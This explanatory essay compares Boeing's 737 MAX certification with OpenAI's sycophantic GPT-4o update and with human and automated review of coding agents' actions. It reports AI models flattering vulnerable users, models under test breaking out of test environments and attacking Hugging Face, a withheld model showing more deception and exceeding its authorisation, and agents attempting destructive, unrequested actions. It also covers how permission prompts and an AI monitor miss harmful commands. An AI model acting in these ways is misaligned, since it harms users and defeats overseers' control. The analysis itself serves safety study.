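The 737 MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

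Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

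Teal later told the House committee that he had not known MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly when he approved the redesign. He also did not know about a simulator test in 2012, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS activating by mistake. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance allows about one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the time makes a large difference:

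movement in 4 seconds = 4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

movement in 10 seconds = 10 × 0.27 = 2.7 degrees

The second figure assumes that MCAS keeps moving the stabiliser for the full ten seconds. Boeing expected pilots to cope with a movement of about one degree. The review team found no studies that supported the four-second assumption and pointed to research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond.

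Some people at Boeing questioned the design. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. Colleagues dismissed both concerns. The House committee found no evidence that the representatives told the FAA about these exchanges, or that any of the four who knew of the ten-second test reported it. As before the Challenger launch, the people with the power to refuse approval did not hear the objections.

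### The safety assessment that Boeing did not revise

Boeing kept a numbered series of requirements for the software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared these requirements with the system safety assessment, which sets out what could fail and how badly.

| Version of the requirements | When MCAS could operate | Did the safety assessment cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speed | Yes |
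| Revision D | High and low speed | No |
| Revision E, which the FAA certified | High and low speed | No |

Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it added low speeds. The team found no documented risk analysis of any version after Revision C.

Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar gap. It covered only the worst case, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. But MCAS made a much more likely failure, a false reading from one sensor, far more dangerous.

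The assessment also used a questionable calculation. MCAS failures in the class that Boeing called hazardous had to have a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a failure by one in a thousand, its figure for how often the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. The software could therefore meet the target with a much higher failure rate:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

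The team said this was not a standard way to show compliance. The method also seems not to account for how the accidents happened, because a false sensor reading could activate MCAS in normal flight.

The FAA received little that would have revealed the change. Boeing did not update its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Important assumptions were in internal documents that Boeing did not have to submit. According to the team, the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but different groups at the agency had received different pieces of information.

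### Five partial approvals

The FAA approved the MAX as an amended version of the original 737, which it had certified in 1967. Under this procedure, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and the parts that the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors fell into neither category, because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. But the sensors affected MCAS, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviewers also examine anything that could affect a change.

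| Decision | Why it could look reasonable | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing described MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system | The older system also moved the stabiliser automatically | MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the controls felt |
| Boeing did not reassess the sensors | They had not changed | A false reading could now push the nose down |
| Boeing did not revise the safety assessment for low speeds | It considered high speed more dangerous | MCAS had gained more power at low speed |
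| Boeing judged repeated activation no worse than a single one | Pilots were expected to correct the stabiliser each time | Pilots might be dealing with several other alarms |
| The FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials did not know about the redesign | Pilots would not know what was moving the stabiliser |

Boeing asked for the last approval within hours of approving the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether it had coordinated the two.

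No one was required to combine these judgements. The review team found that neither Boeing nor the FAA had assessed MCAS as a complete function, and that descriptions of it were scattered across several documents, many of them revised from those for the previous 737. Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to see how the parts worked together. Teal was responsible for major design decisions but did not directly supervise any engineers.

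Boeing's records make the first decision in the table look more deliberate. Notes from a meeting in June 2013 include a warning that presenting MCAS as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan to avoid this. The fragmentation was therefore partly a choice, at least in how Boeing described the system.

### The cost of simulator training

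Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo and wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Teal called this a "design objective". In a contract signed in 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million on that contract alone.

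Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA provisionally agreed. Anyone who later concluded that MCAS required such training would have had to challenge a promise the company had already made to its customers. In 2013 managers had rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

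Managers also kept a countdown clock in a conference room to mark the programme's milestones. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator", but agreed that it reminded staff of the schedule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The 2013 meeting notes are better evidence that pressure affected decisions about MCAS, because they give cost and training as reasons for how Boeing presented the software. The survey does not link pressure to any particular decision about MCAS.

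### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing when their own specialists objected to one of its designs. The disputed designs included the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In the committee's view, the managers were supporting Boeing's business interests.

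Neither dispute was about MCAS, and two examples cannot show how often managers overruled specialists or who was usually right. But FAA managers made these decisions themselves, so returning work from Boeing to the FAA would not solve this problem. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification branch thought outside influence was affecting safety.

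### Boeing's and the FAA's replies

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that the regulations were inadequate if two compliant aircraft could crash within five months.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for treating the MAX as a version of an older aircraft, but it questioned whether the MAX met several other requirements. For example, MCAS might have counted as part of a stall identification system. Under FAA guidance, such a system would not have been acceptable if a single failure could trigger it by mistake.

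Boeing told the committee it had not been required to give the FAA the documents that mentioned the ten-second test. The committee accepted that not every failure to pass on information had broken a rule. Boeing also argued, after the first crash, that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid. That argument is hard to defend, because the Lion Air pilots had counteracted the system more than 20 times without knowing it existed.

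The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, conceded in May 2019 that the agency and Boeing should have classed MCAS as safety-critical. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed MCAS's use of one sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. But Elwell defended the wider system, telling other regulators that there had been one fatality in US aviation in ten years and 90 million flights.

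### Did delegation cause the failure?

Delegation was already widespread when the system achieved that record. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If delegation on this scale were enough to cause disasters, there should have been more of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays involved.

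Elwell's figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It covers only US airlines, so it excludes both crashes, which killed 346 people on foreign airlines. It also includes many aircraft certified before the FAA began to authorise whole companies. The team's worldwide figure, one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, covers foreign airlines but still includes those earlier-certified aircraft.

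Boeing's 787 is a more direct comparison, because Boeing developed it under the company-wide programme. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission when it reviewed the assessment. The FAA's failure to catch that omission is a reason to doubt that an FAA review would necessarily have caught the fault in MCAS.

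The same doubt applies to the months between the two MAX crashes. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analyses after redesigning MCAS. That month the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, a draft FAA report found no breach of the regulations.

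Even so, delegation probably contributed. The review team believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would have demanded a separate analysis of MCAS, and that their involvement would likely have made the design safer. This judgement came after the crashes, but it is plausible because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not anticipated. The FAA delegated the safety documents without knowing that the system they described had become more dangerous. A regulator can reasonably delegate a low-risk item, but it needs a way to find out if the risk changes.

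Barkett and colleagues consider the MAX the clearest illustration of why an industry cannot regulate itself, and recommend that AI developers have evaluators who do not depend on them for money or access. The case best supports the point about access, because the FAA's engineers, whom Boeing did not pay, could not question a redesign they had not heard about.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

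In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and the law prohibits the company's supervisors from interfering with that employee's work. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also required the agency to start revising the rules for amended designs so that reviewers consider the whole aircraft.

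These measures closely match the failures in the MCAS review, but they cannot make the employees fully independent. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA separately took back the power to issue these certificates from Boeing, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it partly restored this power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

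Inspecting each finished aircraft can catch manufacturing faults, such as the missing bolts that let a panel blow out of a nearly new 737 MAX in January 2024. It would not have caught the fault in MCAS, which was part of the design the FAA had approved.

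## OpenAI's release of a flawed GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Three days after completing the release, it began withdrawing the update because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. No regulator had to approve the change, so OpenAI reviewed its own work, as Boeing had largely done with the 737 MAX. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was wrong, but its measurements looked good.

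The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI admits in it that the release was a mistake, but the company also chose what to include. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

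### How OpenAI reviewed updates

By its own count, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Staff tested small changes to the training process separately, and an update typically combined many of them. OpenAI then evaluated the combined model.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI does not say so |
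| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether experienced staff found the model helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's written principles | OpenAI does not say so |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Yes |
| Evaluations of deception and hallucination (made-up facts) | How often the model misbehaved in these ways | Seldom, as OpenAI used them more to track progress |
| Small user trials, or A/B tests | Users' ratings, their preferences between replies, and how much they used the model | OpenAI does not say so |

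OpenAI also tested how models answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It checked models that might be among the most capable for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons. But a model could pass the evaluations that could block a release and still harm a well-meaning user by agreeing with them too readily.

### How separate improvements added up to flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval by flattering or agreeing with users, even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) gives the example of a user who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

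OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model's replies are scored by several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

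An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that an honest reply scores 10 points more than a flattering one on the main signal. One change favours the flattering reply by 7 points and another favours it by 5. The honest reply's lead is then:

first change alone: 10 − 7 = 3

second change alone: 10 − 5 = 5

both changes: 10 − 7 − 5 = −2

Training favours flattery over honesty only after both changes. OpenAI has not published the real weights. It did evaluate the combined model, whereas nobody had assessed MCAS as a complete function. However, OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

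The user trials were a poor substitute for a sycophancy test. They measured thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A good result could mean that the model had become more useful or just better at pleasing people.

OpenAI's method of choosing among versions may have made this worse, because if people like flattery, the version they like best will tend to be a flattering one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that one version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

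### Good numbers against a bad feeling

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when it had done well in evaluations and user trials. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. As before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to wait.

The two accounts differ on how much the testers had said. According to OpenAI, some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, was more specific, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a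 Slack channel to discuss the problem.

Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it in the formal review. If the employees are right, though, the managers had a description of the problem but no measurement of it.

Before deciding whether to release the update, OpenAI could have spent a few days collecting examples from the testers and counting how often HH praised bad ideas. It was already working on tests for sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Waiting would have done little harm, since users already had a working version of ChatGPT.

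This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble.

### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) to reduce the harm |
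| Monday 28 April | Began a full return to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its longer account |

OpenAI learned of its mistake much faster than drug regulators usually learn of theirs, because users complained publicly within hours or days. It could also undo the release, though not the conversations people had already had. OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

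The version OpenAI restored also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a late-March release known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that the "last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. In its own accounts, OpenAI says only that it restored an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour.

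The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was in general use for only about four days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases. The decision to keep GG may have mattered more, but the published evidence does not link particular cases to particular versions.

### A missing test, a preference for numbers, or commercial pressure

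OpenAI admits that it had no test for sycophancy, which is hard to excuse because it had written in its own principles that its models should not be sycophantic. But the missing test does not fully explain the release, since some testers noticed a problem without one. A test might not have stopped the release either, because OpenAI already measured deception and hallucination and seldom let those results block a launch.

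The published evidence best supports the view that OpenAI's process gave more weight to numbers than to judgement. OpenAI says it launched the update despite the testers' doubts because the signals from users were positive, and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a similar account. The lack of a test for sycophancy also fits this explanation, since the numbers looked good without one and the process allowed them to outweigh the testers' doubts.

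Commercial pressure is harder to establish, because OpenAI's account mentions neither competitors nor a deadline. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company had been tracking how often people used ChatGPT since early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which they returned had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokeswoman told them that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

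That is probably true of many users, but people may also come back for flattery. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study does not show that heavy use was harmful. The finding is still a reason not to treat the fact that people return every day as proof that they benefit.

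Commercial goals therefore influenced which numbers OpenAI counted as success. Neither account includes evidence that anyone released HH to meet a deadline or to raise revenue. In July 2025, researchers at Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw it. They do not say whether the person who gave the final approval heard the testers' doubts directly or only in a summary.

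### The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

The evidence of schedule pressure is stronger for GPT-4o's original launch, a year earlier. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that testers had squeezed a new set of safety evaluations into one week to meet it. The evaluations looked for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Three people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

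OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities and warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

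Some of the testing took place before that single week. According to the system card, OpenAI's document describing a model's safety tests, outside experts had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March, about two and a half months before the launch. The dispute is about the final evaluations, and neither side denies that the launch date determined how long they lasted.

Team members also said they had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the story identifies no danger that the tests missed. Neither point shows that a week of testing was enough, and treating them as proof would be a step towards the normalisation of deviance.

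One sensible part of the plan was to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if tests of the newest model revealed anything alarming. This made it easier for reviewers to reject the newest model, because they could do so without cancelling the launch.

A more recent dispute suggests that launch dates continued to affect safety decisions. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story from September 2026, describes emails in which two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI company Hugging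 Face. OpenAI said it took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. The emails are direct evidence that executives gave a release date as a reason not to slow down. Nobody has published such evidence about the April 2025 update.

### What OpenAI promised, and the releases it held back

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release.
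- It would block launches on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when user trials looked good.
- It would add evaluations for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before the general release.
- It would explain the known limitations of even small updates.

The second promise most directly addresses what went wrong, because it changes which evidence can stop a launch. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

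OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

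OpenAI has since improved its measurements. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method called Deployment Simulation. Researchers take real, anonymised conversations with an older model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They count each kind of misbehaviour in these replies to predict how common it will be after release. They tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a problem changed significantly between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests.

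The researchers can also search the simulated replies for problems that nobody thought to test for, which would have been useful in April 2025. But the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method seems less suited to detecting how a user and a flattering model might influence each other over several hours.

OpenAI has held back at least two releases since the rollback. In July 2025 it postponed the release of a model that people could download and run themselves. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* quotes Altman as saying the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He was asking for more evidence, and did not say that testers disliked the model.

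The second case is closer to what OpenAI had promised. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI withheld the model even though it was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. Under its early 2025 process, OpenAI would mostly have used such problems to track progress.

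Even so, the Astra delay does not show that impressions alone can stop a launch, because the researchers who raised concerns also had measurements. The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* attributes the delay to the researchers' concerns. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, so releasing a model with known faults would have been riskier for the company than in 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have published any case in which it withheld a model because testers were uneasy when the metrics looked good.

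### How long outside testers get

Two weeks before the April update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the shorter testing periods reckless.

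The developers and testers give more exact figures. The blogger miclchen collected these with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The table gives the entries for 2025 and 2026. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio are independent evaluators, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

| Model | Developer | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
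|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
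| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Six of the nine periods lasted eight days or less. Under a European Union code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5's period came closest to this, because METR received a first version four weeks before the release. A US order of June 2026 calls for developers to give the government up to 30 days with certain powerful models before other trusted partners receive them, but the arrangement is voluntary, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

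The testing periods in the table do not decline steadily. METR had longer to test GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. It also had three weeks with o3, longer than the "days" in the Financial Times report, perhaps because testers had different access. The table leaves out the developers' own testing and every model for which nobody disclosed a testing period. Google's only entry is a 2024 model, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks".

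Developers also influence what outsiders can learn about the testing. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviews and approves outside testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also has the final say over what its system cards include, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

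Short testing periods can leave testers without an answer. Apollo Research first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. It expected the experiments it needed to take much longer to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on schedule. Testers in the 2024 dispute rushed to finish their work, but Apollo said openly that it could not reach a conclusion, which at least kept anyone from mistaking an incomplete review for a favourable one.

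Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days to test a model where they had once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits, so they couldn't fully use even those days. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited time, access and information can make evaluations less rigorous.

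None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before the April 2025 update measured sycophancy, so it could have run them for another month and obtained the same good results. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate what the expert testers had noticed.

Even a long review before release can come too late for models that act on their own. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

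## Human approval of AI coding agents' actions

Reviewing an agent's actions can stop a harmful step even if nobody noticed the model's fault before its release. Most coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, have relied on the user for this review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked people to approve individual actions. In August, Anthropic began to hand most of the review in its coding agent, Claude Code, to a second AI model. It justified the change with data on how users and a large group of paid testers respond to approval requests.

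### What a permission prompt asks

A permission prompt pauses a coding agent until the user approves or refuses its next action. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to a network, according to *permission modes* in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation. The user can often tell the agent not to ask about similar commands again.

A prompt usually shows the command, which may reveal little about its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex only to replace the word "hello" in one file, but the prompt showed a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both words. One option was to approve the script and stop Codex from asking about that editing command in future, although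 the next edit might be to a more important file.

Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A user who lets an agent run a setup script approves whatever code the script contains, but the approval prompt doesn't show that code. The user has to work out what the command will do and whether it belongs to the task, usually while doing other work.

### 97% of prompts and 61% of plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

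The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are careless, because the 3% of requests they refuse may or may not include the harmful ones. A perfect reviewer who received one harmful request in every 1,000 would approve 99.9% of requests, and by this measure would look more careless than Claude Code's users.

Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans. Claude Code can write a plan for a whole task and ask the user to approve it before changing any files. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't accept everything the agent proposes. But the button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many rejections may be requests for revision. A plan also contains choices on which sensible people differ, whereas most commands are small steps in a task the user has already requested. Users might therefore reject far more plans than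 commands even if they read both equally carefully.

Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Some of these users may have been working in isolated environments where little could go wrong. Still, the 97% figure covers only actions people had a chance to review.

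In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. More than three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These answers are self-reported, and nobody compared them with what the respondents approved.

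### One dangerous command in each session

Measuring the detection rate requires harmful requests that the researchers already know about. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the research company changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

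Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated check's decisions on the same commands:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the others follow by subtraction. The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, and the check's was 89.0%.

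Requiring both the tester and the check to approve every command would have raised the detection rate only slightly, to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch. A second reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the first adds less protection than their own detection rate suggests.

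Testers' detection rate also fell as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more. The check's detection rate stayed the same.

This fall is difficult to interpret because Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts in a given time. If Anthropic planted some commands after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts would mostly have been these faster testers. The detection rate would then be lower after 50 prompts even if no individual had become less careful. Random placement, with sessions of equal length, would largely rule this out.

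The testers were also not working on their own projects. They used a computer that belonged to the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The first effect seems likely to be larger, because many practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment.

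Anthropic also sells the product that includes the automated check, and it published the study when it was making the check the default. It does not say how it chose the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot tell whether they resembled the ones it had designed the check to catch. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the check would have blocked during the study. Those figures matter because a check that blocked every command would have had a detection rate of 100%.

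These weaknesses make the exact size of the gap between 13.6% and 89.0% doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Professional testers approved 910 clearly dangerous commands, and people working on their own projects would have to be several times more attentive to match the check.

### The automated check

Claude Code's automated check is a second AI model that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. It blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might otherwise influence its decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and repeated blocks return control to the user. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the check stopped it when it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

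Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports earlier results from real use inside the company. The check missed about nine (17%) of 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The collection therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, so the check's performance on those is unknown.

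In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to clean up proposed code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that people should stay involved because instructions are often imprecise, and even a perfect model cannot recover what the user meant if that information is missing.

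Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those that used the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions. If a blocked attempt alone could get a session flagged, the automated group would contain many sessions without harm, which would lower its percentage.

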